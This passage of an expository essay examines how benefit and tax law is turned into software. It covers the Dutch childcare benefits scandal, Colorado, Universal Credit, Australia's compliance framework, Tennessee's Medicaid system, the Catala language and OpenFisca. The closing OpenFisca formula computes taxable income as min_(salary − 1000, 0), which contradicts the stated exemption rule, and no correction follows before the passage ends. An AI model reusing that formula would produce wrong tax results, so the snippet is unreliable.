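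Officials, not software, chose the all-or-nothing reading after taking legal advice. They defended it in court and applied it to files they had examined themselves. As in the manual phases of Robodebt, human checks did not help, because the staff followed the same rule.

Officials were also behind some of the harshest practices. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to pursue organisers of fraud. In a case known as CAF 11, it investigated a childminding agency, and the Benefits department stopped payments to the agency's customers as a group. Investigators found no evidence of fraud at the agency, but the department went on treating the parents as suspects. Top officials discussed a working assumption that 80% of the people in such groups were in the wrong, though they had no figures to support it. To clear 7,000 requests for affordable repayment plans, a February 2016 memo proposed labelling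 every parent who owed more than €3,000 malicious or grossly negligent, without any check.

The terms of the department's funding added to the pressure. It received €25 million for extra checks on the condition that it recouped the sum every year by cutting incorrect payments, and it worked on that basis until 2019.

### The inquiries

The 2020 inquiry concentrated on what ministers and senior officials had known. Its remit excluded the risk profiles, so it provides little evidence about how much harm the model did. The committee concluded that the government, parliament and the administrative judges had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

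The House then asked the Venice Commission for an outside view. In October 2021 the commission recommended considering hardship clauses in future laws, simpler complaint procedures, and a way for judges to warn the other branches of government about laws that keep causing problems. It also suggested reviewing new legislation early in some circumstances, including when officials have not followed the State Advocate's advice. Such a review would have led someone to re-examine the 2009 decision.

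A second parliamentary inquiry examined fraud policy across social security. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly "blind to people and justice", 2024), blames all three branches of government. The inquiry found that the law had erased the difference between fraud and mistakes, and that officials had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment when they used data to look for fraud. It warned that this "could happen again tomorrow" because the underlying patterns remained.

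They recommended testing laws against the constitution and moving the administrative judges out of the Council of State. They also wanted the government to give terms the same meaning throughout social security. Shared definitions would leave an encoder with fewer choices, but they would not have prevented the all-or-nothing rule, which did not depend on an undefined term.

### Compensation and the number of victims

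The government's first compensation offer, in October 2018, was €500 to the CAF 11 parents for each half-year they had waited beyond two years for a decision on their objections. By late December 2019 the government had paid fuller compensation to 280 of the 287 parents in that case. It then opened a much wider scheme, and by November 2021 about 15,000 people had received €30,000, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal*.

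The government at first expected a few thousand victims. By June 2026, more than 68,000 people had come forward and the government had compensated 44,000, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The article relays an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims. At €30,000 or more each, those 20,000 people would have received at least €600 million.

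The dispute is about whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their benefit. If it had not, the government treated them as victims, because they had no chance to respond. The authority had records of the letters it had sent, but the ministry assumed the records were incomplete and believed parents who said they had received nothing. Government auditors concluded in 2026 that the records were accurate. NRC's sources say the junior ministers in charge knew of the records and blocked their use. The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but said it could not tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

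When evidence was lacking, the compensation scheme thus favoured parents as strongly as the old system had favoured the state. After what the tax authority had done, it was reasonable to believe parents at first. It is harder to defend leaving that assumption untested for years when officials had warned from the beginning that many of these parents had received letters.

### What a record of the choice could have changed

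An *interpretation register* is an up-to-date list of the interpretive choices made in turning policy into code, with the source text, alternatives, reasons and owner of each. In 2009, an entry for this rule would have had to name an owner, which would have raised the question of why the Benefits department was deciding a matter of calculation that was another ministry's responsibility.

The entry could have helped Weekers as well. In early 2013 his officials told him that he had no legal alternative to full recovery, but he would have read in the register that the State Advocate had identified one. He might still have followed the latest ruling, but he would have known that the department had chosen the position the judges were upholding. In 2016 a parent's lawyer could have cited the same advice against the department, along with its managers' decision to allow proportionate awards. That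 would have required giving parents access to the register, and the Venice Commission was told that the department had apparently withheld general instructions from the case files it gave to the courts.

A register would have been less useful once the judges had approved the rule, because by the end of 2012 the entry could have listed a written legal opinion, a reason and the backing of the highest court. The Council of State has required public bodies to disclose the assumptions in software they rely on, but secrecy was not the main obstacle by then, since the judges were stating the rule openly in their rulings. Zijlstra found only two legal authors who had criticised those rulings before October 2019, both near the end of the period.

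The entry would also have needed figures on the rule's effects, such as how many parents had to repay everything despite proving 95% of their costs. In 2018 a deputy director at the Ministry of Social Affairs asked the tax authority several times for simpler figures, on how many parents faced high repayments and how large the sums were, and got no answer.

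## Software that removes discretion or misstates the rule

In the four cases below, software contributed more to the harm than it did in the Dutch case. Colorado's benefits software contained rules that were not in any law. Britain's Universal Credit system applied a regulation correctly but produced absurd results. An Australian system kept applying the old version of a law after parliament had changed it, and Tennessee's system cut off disabled people without properly checking every way they could qualify.

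### Colorado: a question with no law behind it

In 2004 Colorado began using new software to administer its public benefits. Programmers built in rules that had no basis in law, including one that made the system ask applicants whether they were beggars. Citron uses the system as an example of how encoding can change policy.

A rule like this is a bug, since no reading of the law supports it, but an ordinary check can miss it. A tester who goes through the statute section by section, looking for the matching code, will find nothing missing. To catch the extra question, the tester has to start from each question on the screen and look for the provision that requires it.

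Such a question can do harm even if the program ignores the answer, because an applicant may take offence and give up. If the program uses the answer, the applicant may struggle to get the mistake corrected. Citron warns that officials hearing appeals tend to presume the computer is right.

Whoever encodes Ana's benefit cannot avoid choosing between nights and days, but nothing forced anyone in Colorado to ask about begging.

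### Universal Credit: two paydays in one month

Universal Credit tops up low incomes, and software recalculates each award every month. These months, called "assessment periods", run from the date of the person's claim. Regulation 54 of the Universal Credit Regulations 2013 bases the calculation on "the actual amounts received in that period". Most employers report wages to the tax authority as they pay them, and the software uses those reports.

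The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) concerned four single mothers whose paydays fell close to the end of their assessment periods. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month, so when a month ended on a weekend, her salary came a day or two early, often in a period that already included one. The next period then had none.

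The swings in Johnson's benefit did not even out because of the *work allowance*, the amount parents can earn each month before their benefit is reduced. In 2018 it was £192 for people in her position, and each pound above it reduced the award by 63p. She could use only one allowance in a period with two salaries, and none in a period without pay.

Johnson earned £472 a month and could receive at most about £950 in benefit. On those figures, two periods would work out like this:

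| | One salary in each period | Two salaries, then none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First award | £950 − 63% × (£472 − £192) = £773.60 | £950 − 63% × (£944 − £192) = £476.24 |
| Second award | £773.60 | £950.00 |
| Total | £1,547.20 | £1,426.24 |

The early payday costs her £120.96, which is 63% of one work allowance. In 2018 a claimant with her dates had four periods without a salary, so the loss for the year was about £484. Johnson told the court she was losing about £500.

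The swings also left the women short of money in some months, and they fell behind with rent or went to food banks. Although Universal Credit was supposed to encourage people to work, Claire Woods turned down a promotion because being paid the higher salary twice in one period would have reduced her award to nothing. She also gave up a plan to gain experience in the National Health Service, which pays on the last working day of the month, and took secretarial and waitressing jobs with safer paydays.

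The number of people affected was uncertain, but the judges thought it might be 85,000.

A lower court had ruled for the women in 2019 by interpreting regulation 54 to let officials adjust for an early payday. It reasoned that earnings "based on" the amounts received need not equal them. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading because it would have raised the same question about every bonus, commission and lump sum, and because the government had designed the system so that a computer could calculate awards without an official's judgement. The program had therefore encoded regulation 54 correctly. The women still won, because the judges found it irrational for the minister to refuse to add an exception for early paydays.

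The judges interpreted the regulation partly in light of the software it was written for, because automation was one of the regulation's purposes. Normally, programmers have to fit software to the law. The judges also agreed with the lower court that nobody may distort a regulation to save a design that is legally wrong.

### Would the fix have cost too much?

The government argued that changing the software would be too expensive. Neil Couling, the official in charge of the programme, said the system had cost £1.3 billion by September 2018 and would need about £1 billion more. He believed that enabling it to alter assessment periods would require a complete rebuild, costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. His colleague Debbie McMahon estimated that solving the payday problem would cost at least about £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. Correcting a case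 by hand would take about an hour and a half.

The objection to manual correction was serious. Manual correction for 85,000 people would take 127,500 hours, or about 75 full-time staff for a year. But McMahon's minimum cost for changing the software works out at about £86 per person, less than Johnson lost each time her salary came early.

Lady Justice Rose, who wrote the main judgment, did not accept that the program was impossible to modify. Officials know years ahead which paydays will fall on weekends or bank holidays. The computer could look for two roughly equal salaries in a period that ends around payday and move the second into the next period. She observed that the government had amended the regulations many times before "without fatally upsetting the computer".

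Meers's case note *Fatally upsetting the computer* takes its title from that phrase and attributes the problem to the design of the computer system. In the court's view, the regulations were at fault. A programmer who had quietly moved Johnson's salary to the right month would have helped her but departed from regulation 54, which only the minister could propose changing.

Nobody seems to have chosen this outcome. The policy papers from 2011 and 2012 that the government gave the court contained no sign that officials had warned ministers about early paydays. One official assumed in evidence that employers would report the contractual payday even when they paid early. The tax authority's guidance told employers to do that, and some of the women would have avoided the problem if their employers had followed it.

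Three days after the ruling, a minister told MPs that the government would not appeal, according to the House of Commons' *Universal Credit* (2020). The government put forward a remedy on 20 October, within four months of the ruling, in regulations that let it move a reported salary into another period, according to the UK Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*.

People who had already lost money had a harder time. In December 2020 an MP asked whether the government would compensate them. The reply, in the UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2020), explained how the new rules would work "in future". In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a tribunal judge set aside four decisions from 2020 about one claimant as unlawful and told the department to make them again. Two of them predated the Court of Appeal's ruling.

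### Australia: the law changed but the program did not

Unemployed Australians have to apply for jobs and attend appointments to keep their benefits. The government penalises those who repeatedly fail to do so under the Targeted Compliance Framework. Officials once had to reduce or cancel payments for persistent failures. Legislation passed in 2022 required a human decision-maker to consider the person's circumstances first, as AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* explains.

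In invented code, the program needed to change from the first of these lines to the second:

`if persistent_failure: cancel_payment()`

`if persistent_failure: refer_to_officer()`

The first line correctly encoded the old law, but it became a bug when the law changed. Testing the program against its original specification would not have revealed the bug, because the specification was out of date too.

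From April 2022 to July 2024, the system automatically cancelled the payments of 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* adds 45 people whose payments the system cancelled under another section of the same Act. The total of 1,009 is consistent with the "more than 1,000" in InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. These decisions were unlawful, but some of the people might have lost their payments anyway if an official had considered their circumstances.

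AAP says the 2022 law followed the Royal Commission into Robodebt, but the Commission did not report until July 2023. The unlawful cancellations continued for about a year after the Commission reported.

There were only about 35 cancellations a month, which may help explain why they went on for so long. In November 2024, staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) told the Ombudsman's office that some cancellations might be unlawful. ACOSS, which had also warned about Robodebt, raised its own concerns nine days later.

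The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in February 2025 and published his first report that August. He found that DEWR and Services Australia had acted "contrary to the law". According to InnovationAus, he also found that DEWR had never developed a safeguard the legislation required for automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) records that both agencies accepted his seven recommendations.

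A second report followed in December 2025. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that applied to the department and noted that it shared responsibility for some of them with Services Australia. With two agencies running the scheme, each could have assumed the other was updating the system.

### Tennessee: routes to coverage that the system missed

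TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, covers about 1.7 million people. They can qualify through more than 40 categories with different rules, so a person who no longer fits one category may still fit another. State policy was to renew coverage automatically if available information showed that someone qualified in any category.

Several Medicaid categories protect disabled people who used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit that comes with Medicaid. For example, a person who became disabled before age 22 may lose SSI when they start receiving Social Security because a parent has retired or died. Federal law requires the state to ignore that Social Security income so the person can keep Medicaid.

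In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee describes an eligibility system that Tennessee introduced in 2019. The consulting firm Deloitte built it, and Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of People’s Medicaid* puts the cost at more than $400 million. The system did not reliably load the data that identified former SSI recipients. When the state transferred Michael Hill's record, the system put him in a category that ignored less of his income than the correct one. He appeared to earn too much, so the state moved to end his coverage. The state did not put him in the correct category until April 2020.

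The state argued that the program considered every category, and that mistakes came from inaccurate data, staff errors or other defects. Someone reading only the code might have agreed, because it contained rules for every category. Judge Waverly Crenshaw rejected the argument, finding that without the data it needed, the system had in practice closed some categories to disabled people who qualified for them. He ruled that this violated the Americans with Disabilities Act.

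Letters to people losing coverage nevertheless said that the state had considered different kinds of coverage. Until December 2022, the letters cited a 95-page set of regulations as the legal basis for the decision. More than 179,000 people received one. Kimberly Hagan, the official with the final say over the system's design, admitted that federal law required a specific citation but said that other changes to the system had seemed more urgent.

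The letters made it hard to appeal. To get a hearing, people had to allege a mistake that would change the outcome, but nobody had told them how the system had assessed them in each category. When a call-centre worker asked Samantha Turner why she was appealing on behalf of two of her children, she said, "I don't know what you want me to say, we're eligible." The children were eligible, but a defect had stopped the system from giving them the temporary coverage it should have granted along with their parents'. The state closed both appeals without a hearing.

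Between March 2019 and October 2022, people filed 88,604 appeals on time, and the state resolved 74,629 of them (84%) in the appellant's favour without a hearing. That percentage isn't the system's error rate, because people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, and some may have won only after sending in missing documents. It also excludes people who lost coverage wrongly and never appealed. The 179,000 letters don't measure wrongful terminations either, since many recipients may have been ineligible.

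Thirty-five people sued in 2020, and the judge ruled in August 2024, according to NCLEJ's *Federal court*. He also found that the state had violated the Medicaid Act and the constitutional right to due process, though he accepted that the system worked as intended for hundreds of thousands of people. He left the remedy for a later stage.

### What would have caught each error

| System | What went wrong | A check that could have exposed it |
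| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado | The program asked a question that no law required | Trace every question back to a legal provision |
| Universal Credit | The program followed a regulation that did not allow for early paydays | Run a year of real paydays against every possible claim date |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | The program applied the old law | When a law changes, list every program that relies on it |
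| Tennessee | The program lacked data for some categories | Enter a real person from each category and see whether coverage continues |

An agency that ran only one of these checks could easily miss the other errors. Tracing questions back to the law, for example, would have found nothing wrong with Universal Credit. Comparing its code with regulation 54 would not have helped either, because the two matched.

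Different people also had to act in each case. DEWR and Services Australia could have corrected their system without a change in the law, and Hagan could have prioritized the missing data. In Britain, a minister had to change the regulations first.

The evidence for Colorado comes from a law review article, so it is weaker than the evidence for the other three systems, which judges or an ombudsman investigated.

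### Caseworkers make mistakes too

Defenders of automation can reply that caseworkers also get decisions wrong and may treat the same person differently from one another. The Tennessee ruling contains plenty of support for this. A worker's error caused the coverage problems of the Turners' third child, a newborn. Another worker wrongly concluded that Patrick Guyton, a disabled man, belonged in a different category, because the marker for the right one was not in its "normal place" on the system. Staff then overlooked the proof his mother had sent.

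Software should also be compared with the caseworkers agencies actually have. Ho and colleagues point out that state agencies are turning to AI while short of staff, after decades without the resources to modernise. Overworked caseworkers may make more mistakes than a flawed program.

Suppose caseworkers decide 100,000 cases and get 5,000 wrong at random. A program decides the same cases correctly, except that it wrongly refuses all 1,000 people in one rare category. The program makes a fifth as many mistakes, so an agency that cared only about the total should choose it.

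For the 1,000 people in that category, the program is much worse. With caseworkers, each of them had a 95% chance of a correct decision. Someone wrongly refused could apply again, and a second caseworker would have a 5% chance of also getting it wrong. The program will refuse the same person every time. Carlissa Caudill, who had severe lung disease and received SSI, lost her TennCare coverage in September 2019. She reapplied twice that month, and the state wrongly refused her both times. It restored her coverage in November, after a legal aid group wrote to say that she received SSI.

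This example favours caseworkers because it assumes that they make their mistakes independently. They often share a manual and training, as staff did in the manual phases of Robodebt, in which case a second opinion from a colleague does not help. The advantage of human judgement is greatest for slips and oversights, and much smaller when the instructions are wrong.

Encoded errors can also be expensive to find. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its cost against its benefit, under a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Citron argues that the test works badly for software, because deciphering a system has a high fixed cost while the benefit builds up one case at a time. If an expert would charge $50,000 to find an error that costs each of 1,000 people $600 a year, no single claimant could justify the fee, even though together they lose $600,000 a year.

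The reply is therefore right that automation can reduce the total number of mistakes, but that does not justify leaving a known error in place, especially one that affects disabled people. None of these four cases provides the figures for a proper comparison. That would require checking a random sample of decisions from before and after automation, broken down by category.

Correcting a program once can help everyone the error affects, but somebody has to order the correction. Tennessee knew about its missing data and had an official with the final say over the system, yet it did not properly load two of the disability markers until April 2023, nearly four years after the statewide launch.

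## Catala: code written beside the legal text

When a law changes, a programmer has to find the lines of code that depend on it before correcting them. In French income tax software this can be hopeless. An article on *Catala* in the bulletin of France's computing society prints one expression from the software and concludes that only the person who wrote it could say which article of law it implements.

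Catala is a programming language in which the programmer copies each article of law into the file and writes the code for it directly underneath, a practice called *literate programming*. Researchers at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, designed it with lawyers, mainly for taxes and social benefits. They named it after Pierre Catala, a law professor who built an early computer database of court cases.

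### Rules that hold until an exception applies

Statutes usually state a general rule first and add exceptions later, whereas programmers often write the most specific cases first and finish with a catch-all. The main example in *Catala*, the 2021 paper that introduced the language, is section 121 of the US tax code. It begins with the general rule that people who sell their home can leave the profit out of their taxable income if they owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. Further down, it caps the untaxed profit at $250,000, then raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. A later paragraph withdraws the exclusion from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years.

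Classical logic handles exceptions badly because a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one. Under section 121, learning that the seller used the exclusion last year removes the conclusion that the seller qualifies for it now. *Default logic* allows conclusions to be withdrawn in this way. A default consists of a precondition, a conclusion and a set of exceptions, and the conclusion holds if the precondition is true and no exception applies. The team that encoded the British Nationality Act in 1986 had already run into this limit of classical logic with the act's rule on abandoned infants.

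Sarah Lawsky, a law professor, formalised this way of reading legislation in *A Logic for Statutes* (2017), and Catala's documentation credits her with the language's core concept. She favours a version that also ranks the rules, so that an exception can have its own exceptions. In the most general form of that logic, a program works out the ranking as it runs. Catala's designers tried this but found the result nearly impossible to explain, and they did not need it for the statutes they had examined. In Catala, whoever writes the code fixes the ranking in advance, so a reader can check it without running the program.

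### Section 121 in code

Slightly simplified, the cap takes two lines:

`definition cap equals $250,000`

`exception definition cap under condition joint_rule_applies consequence equals $500,000`

The first line goes under paragraph (b)(1) of the section and the second under (b)(2)(A). The name `joint_rule_applies` stands for the conditions in the second paragraph: the couple file a joint tax return, at least one of them meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and neither has used the exclusion too recently. The word `exception` gives the second line priority.

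| Seller | Rules that apply | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single owner | The base rule | $250,000 |
| Qualifying couple | The base rule and one exception | $500,000 |
| Qualifying couple, but the programmer forgot the word `exception` | Two rules of equal rank | None: the program stops |
| Widow who fits two exceptions | Two exceptions of equal rank | None: the program stops |
| Single owner, but the program has no base rule | No rule | None: the program stops |

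The widow could be a real case. Section 121 has a separate rule that gives $500,000 to a surviving spouse who sells within two years of the death. Couples can also file a joint return for the year one of them dies, so a widow who sells later that year might fit both exceptions. Under the 2021 paper's definition of the language, the program stops even though both exceptions would give her $500,000.

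When rules conflict, many languages would use whichever came first or last in the file. Catala instead gives an error message showing the conflicting lines and the legal articles above them. Its *Tutorial* describes such a message as "an invitation to call the lawyer in your team".

The tutorial then resolves a conflict between two articles without the lawyer's input. In its fictional tax code, Article 5 charges people without children 20% on income up to $100,000, and Article 6 exempts people who earn less than $10,000. A childless person with $8,000 owes $1,600 under Article 5 and nothing under Article 6. The tutorial ranks Article 6 higher because it comes later and favours the taxpayer. Those are respectable reasons, but the finished code omits them and records only that Article 6 is an exception to Article 5.

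Stopping leaves the person whose case triggered the conflict without a decision until somebody resolves it. Developers can look for conflicts before launch with *CUTECat*, which generates test cases automatically.

Catala gives less protection when a rule is missing. If no rule sets an amount, the program stops, but a yes-or-no condition counts as false unless a rule makes it true. The designers based this default on the way statutes work. If a programmer leaves out one way of qualifying for a benefit, the program will refuse everyone who qualifies only that way, without an error message. Tennessee's system did much the same to disabled people when it lacked the data for their category.

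### A lawyer and a programmer at one screen

Catala's developers interviewed lawyers and programmers inside a large French administration. Its legal department wrote a specification in ordinary language, and the programmers worked from it, often without looking at the statute again. The specification was frequently unclear, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, but budgets limited how many they could write.

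Catala's developers propose that a lawyer and a programmer go through the legal text together instead. They do not expect lawyers to write code. According to Catala's handbook, the lawyer should decide what the program does, while the programmer keeps the code clear and makes it work with the agency's other systems. This addresses a problem that Escher and colleagues saw in their mixed teams, where programmers treated the written design as final.

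The work is slow because the pair must consider every situation the text could apply to. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of section 121. But the work exposes gaps in the statute early. The first version of Catala had no unit of time longer than a day, so the team had to write the "2 years" in section 121 as 730 days. They found a tax regulation that supports counting 365 days to a year.

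Keeping the law and code together should also make updates easier, because when parliament amends an article, the programmer knows which code to check. That would have helped with the Australian system that kept cancelling payments under an old rule, but only once somebody had noticed that the law had changed.

Catala's approach depends on lawyers being able to read the code. The developers tested this on 18 law students in Paris, none of whom had programmed before. After an introduction to the project and to section 121, the students had ten minutes to read the code and 15 minutes to ask questions. The developers had planted an error by reversing a comparison, so that "at most" became "at least" or the other way round. At the end, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law specified, but only two of them had spotted the error.

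The researchers found this very encouraging after a two-hour course, but it also means that five people were ready to certify a faulty program. American tax lawyers would probably do better than French students reading an unfamiliar statute, but the planted error was easy to find by comparing the code with the text.

The tutorial contains a similar mistake. Article 6 exempts people earning "less than $10,000", but in one published version the code beneath it exempts anyone whose income is `<= $10,000`. A childless person who earns exactly $10,000 owes $2,000 under the text but nothing under the code. An advantage of the method is that a reader can find this error in seconds, but only by comparing the two lines.

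### What the machine-checked proof covers

Agencies cannot easily replace their old computer systems, so Catala's compiler translates programs into ordinary languages such as Python, C and Java. The family benefits program takes about half a millisecond to run when translated into the language OCaml. Translation could introduce errors, though, because these languages have no built-in equivalent of Catala's defaults and exceptions.

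The developers therefore proved the most delicate step correct with F*, a *proof assistant* (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). The theorem guarantees that an amount of money in the Catala version remains an amount of money after translation, and that if the original calculation produces $500,000, so does the translated one. The proof is about 3,500 lines long and took one person a month. While working on it, the developers found that the theorem they had first meant to prove was false, and replaced it with a variant that still gives this guarantee.

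The proof leaves out some features of the language, including date calculations. It also covers a separate model of the translation step, not the compiler's own version, which is about 100 lines long. The developers compared the two by eye. The project's documentation therefore calls the certification "partial".

None of this concerns the meaning of the law, so the translation into Python would preserve a wrong reading as faithfully as a right one. In one passage, the 2021 paper goes further and describes an executable specification that "obviates the need for an expert legal interpretation of implicit semantics". The proof doesn't support that, and the handbook more sensibly leaves the decisions to lawyers.

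In a related criticism, COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, argues in its review of *Catala* that Catala's stated aim of "semantic equivalence" with the law assumes that a single document contains all the relevant meaning. But courts reinterpret provisions, and fundamental rights can limit how those provisions apply. The Dutch court's reversal in October 2019, for example, changed the correct encoding of the repayment rule without any change to the statute.

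### The error in the family benefits calculator

France's family benefits depend on the number and age of the children, the household's income and where the family lives. After encoding the rules, the developers compared their results with the official online simulator and found no differences. But the simulator could not handle a child in the custody of social services, so they also read its source code, which is part of OpenFisca.

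They found that the simulator's code was missing an exception. Under article L755-12 of the Social Security Code, the income cap does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. Without that exception, a well-off family with one child there could have seen too low an estimate. OpenFisca's maintainers corrected the error after the developers reported it.

The test cases had missed this, presumably because none of them described such a family. Encoding the law article by article made the error harder to overlook, since an encoder who skips L755-12 leaves a paragraph of law with no code under it. The article is clear, so this was a bug. The error was in a simulator, so it does not show that the benefits agency underpaid anyone.

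### 31 January plus one month

A person has a month from 31 January to file a claim. There is no 31 February, so the program has to choose another date. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, compared how common software does this. In a year that is not a leap year, the results are:

| Method | One month after 31 January |
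| --- | --- |
| Round down (Java's standard library, a popular Python add-on) | 28 February |
| Round up | 1 March |
| Carry the extra days over (Coreutils, a set of command-line tools, and the library Catala first used) | 3 March |
| Catala's current default | None: the program stops |

The difference can change how much of a profit is taxable. Suppose a man dies on 29 February 2024 and his widow sells their home on 1 March 2026 at a profit of $500,000. Section 121 lets her exclude the whole profit from tax if she sells "not later than 2 years after" his death, but only $250,000 if she sells later. Java calculates that the two years end on 28 February 2026, so she is a day late and $250,000 of the profit is taxable. Coreutils calculates that they end on 1 March, so none of the profit is taxable.

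Standard spreadsheet functions can give inconsistent results for the same person. For somebody born on 29 February 2004, one function puts the 18th birthday on 28 February 2022, but another calculates the person's age on that day as 17.

Programmers can also change a result by tidying up code. Two months after 31 March is 31 May, but adding one month twice gives 30 May or 1 June, because April has no 31st and the program has to round to 30 April or 1 May.

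The law sometimes settles how to round a date. French civil procedure rounds deadlines down, for example, but that rule does not extend to other areas, and some European rules treat a month as 30 days. Monat and colleagues conclude that no single convention would work everywhere. They also recognise that a programmer who picks one arbitrarily is interpreting the law, and that a person who loses out could challenge the agency in court. Catala therefore stops by default when a date needs rounding. A programmer can specify rounding up or down for a block of code, and is supposed to justify the choice, for example by citing a provision.

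To help agencies find the problem before a claimant's case stops the program, the researchers connected Catala to Mopsa, a tool that analyses programs without running them. Mopsa works through each calculation twice, once rounding up and once rounding down. It tracks conditions that cover many dates at once, such as "the day is 29, the month is February and the year is divisible by four", instead of checking each date individually. If the two results could differ, it warns the programmer and describes the dates responsible.

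Many ambiguous dates are harmless. If a rule depends on whether a date plus one month falls on or before 15 March, rounding cannot change the outcome, because it only moves the resulting date between the end of one month and the start of the next.

In other rules, a one-day difference in rounding can change the result for much longer. One calculation in the French housing benefit program adds two years to a date of birth, moves to the first day of the resulting month, and checks whether today is earlier. For someone born on 29 February 2024, adding two years gives 29 February 2026, which doesn't exist. Rounding down leads to 1 February 2026 and rounding up to 1 March, so the check gives different answers throughout February.

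Mopsa found two such problems in that program automatically. The researchers found 16 more after manually supplying some durations that the tool could not yet trace. Ten of the problems could arise only for dates before 2023. Leap-day errors affect a small share of people, but about one person in 1,461 is born on 29 February, which would be roughly 3,800 of the 5.5 million who receive the benefit.

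The team decided to round up when calculating the program's age limits, so a person born on 29 February reaches each age on 1 March in non-leap years. This delays payments that start at a given age by a day and extends payments that end at one by a day. The team was still trying to reach the agencies for clarification when it published. It thought it would be better to calculate both ways and use the result that favours the claimant, in line with a general principle of French social security law.

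So the researchers knew which choice they were making and that it was somebody else's to make. Although they recorded it in the code, still nobody was responsible for it.

### Choices that Catala leaves hidden

Mopsa can test rounding because somebody has already listed the possible answers. Nobody has done that for "half of the month". In Catala, the rule for Ana's benefit might look like this:

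`definition benefit under condition nights / days_in_month >= 50% consequence equals €200`

A lawyer would read this line directly below a sentence that does not mention nights, and might ask why the code does. That is better than finding the same line deep in an agency's software. But two lawyers who both think of care as overnight care would see nothing odd, and the program would never report a conflict because it contains only one reading.

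The choice of what to ask people is even harder to see. The tutorial advises programmers to declare the program's data at the top of the file, since these declarations often do not belong to any article. The list of facts the program needs, which shapes the claim form, therefore has the least legal text beside it. If the list includes nights but not days, someone reading the articles may never think about the omission. A default for missing evidence may not be in the file at all, because another system can fill in the value before it calls the Catala program.

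Catala also does not require anyone to record why a reading was chosen or who approved it. In *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, Guintchev (2025) lists the lack of explicit reasons and the difficulty for non-experts as general drawbacks of writing laws in formal languages. A Catala programmer can add a comment giving the reason and the approver's name, but the program runs the same without one. COHUBICOL warns that others could treat the coders' version as authoritative anyway.

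Catala might have helped with the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, but only for a time. In 2009 a programmer would have had to put the code for the rule under the text of the Childcare Act, where a reader could have seen that the Act did not require it. Once the judges had upheld the rule, the department could have pasted in their ruling, since Catala files can include court decisions as well as statutes.

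### Use in government

The evidence that people are developing Catala is much stronger than the evidence that governments rely on it. According to OCaml (2026), whose package archive distributes the compiler, version 1.0.0 was in testing on 19 January 2026. The documentation for version 1.1.0 still described Catala as a research project with an unstable compiler that lacked some features. The French government's code catalogue, code.gouv.fr, records new work on Catala dated 27 May 2026.

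Version 1.2.0 of Catala, which the developers labelled a pre-release, gives programmers finer control over how each date calculation is rounded and adds a website for trying simple programs without installing anything. It also lets programmers display all the rules and exceptions for a value as a tree, which should help a lawyer check how they are ranked. The developers named the release after *Blanco*, the French case that made the state answerable in the administrative courts for its public services.

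The handbook recommends Catala to agencies that run taxes and benefits, and urges caution about automating any other kind of law. The main obstacle for an agency may be the size of its existing system, because it would have to repeat the housing benefit exercise for every benefit it pays, then keep the results up to date.

France's tax authority has chosen a less drastic route for income tax. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko report in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021) that it was officially moving its production system to Mlang, a compiler separate from Catala that some of the same researchers built. Mlang modernises how the authority's existing code runs, so the authority does not have to rewrite that code from the statutes, and the interpretive choices already in it remain.

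## OpenFisca and publicly shared rule models

*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports that the French tax authority published parts of the source code of its income tax program after numerous freedom-of-information requests. OpenFisca's contributors work directly from a country's tax and benefit legislation, so they don't have to wait for an agency to release its program. They write their own encoding of the legislation and publish it for anyone to run, correct or build on.

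### The parts of a model

OpenFisca separates its engine, which contains no law, from its *country packages*, each of which holds one country's rules. Extensions add local rules, such as those of Paris and Rennes.

Each package describes persons and the groups they belong to, such as households and families, because the law assesses some benefits for an individual and others for a group. A *variable* is a property of a person or group, such as a date of birth or the basic income a family can get in a month. According to OpenFisca's *Variables and formulas*, the user must supply some variables, and a *formula* calculates the others. *Parameters* are the figures that governments keep revising, such as tax rates. Each value has a start date and can link to its legal source.

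Even sorting people into groups can require interpretation. If a child lives alternately with Ana and Ben, whoever encodes the rules has to decide whose household the child belongs to.

### A formula with a date

OpenFisca's documentation uses an invented flat tax on monthly salaries. The rate is 20% in 2015, 25% in 2016 and 30% from 2017. From January 2017 the tax no longer applies to the first 1,000 that a person earns. Slightly shortened, the new formula in one published version is:

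```
def formula_2017(person, period, parameters):
    taxable = min_(person('salary', period) - 1000, 0)
    return taxable * parameters(period).taxes.salary.rate
```

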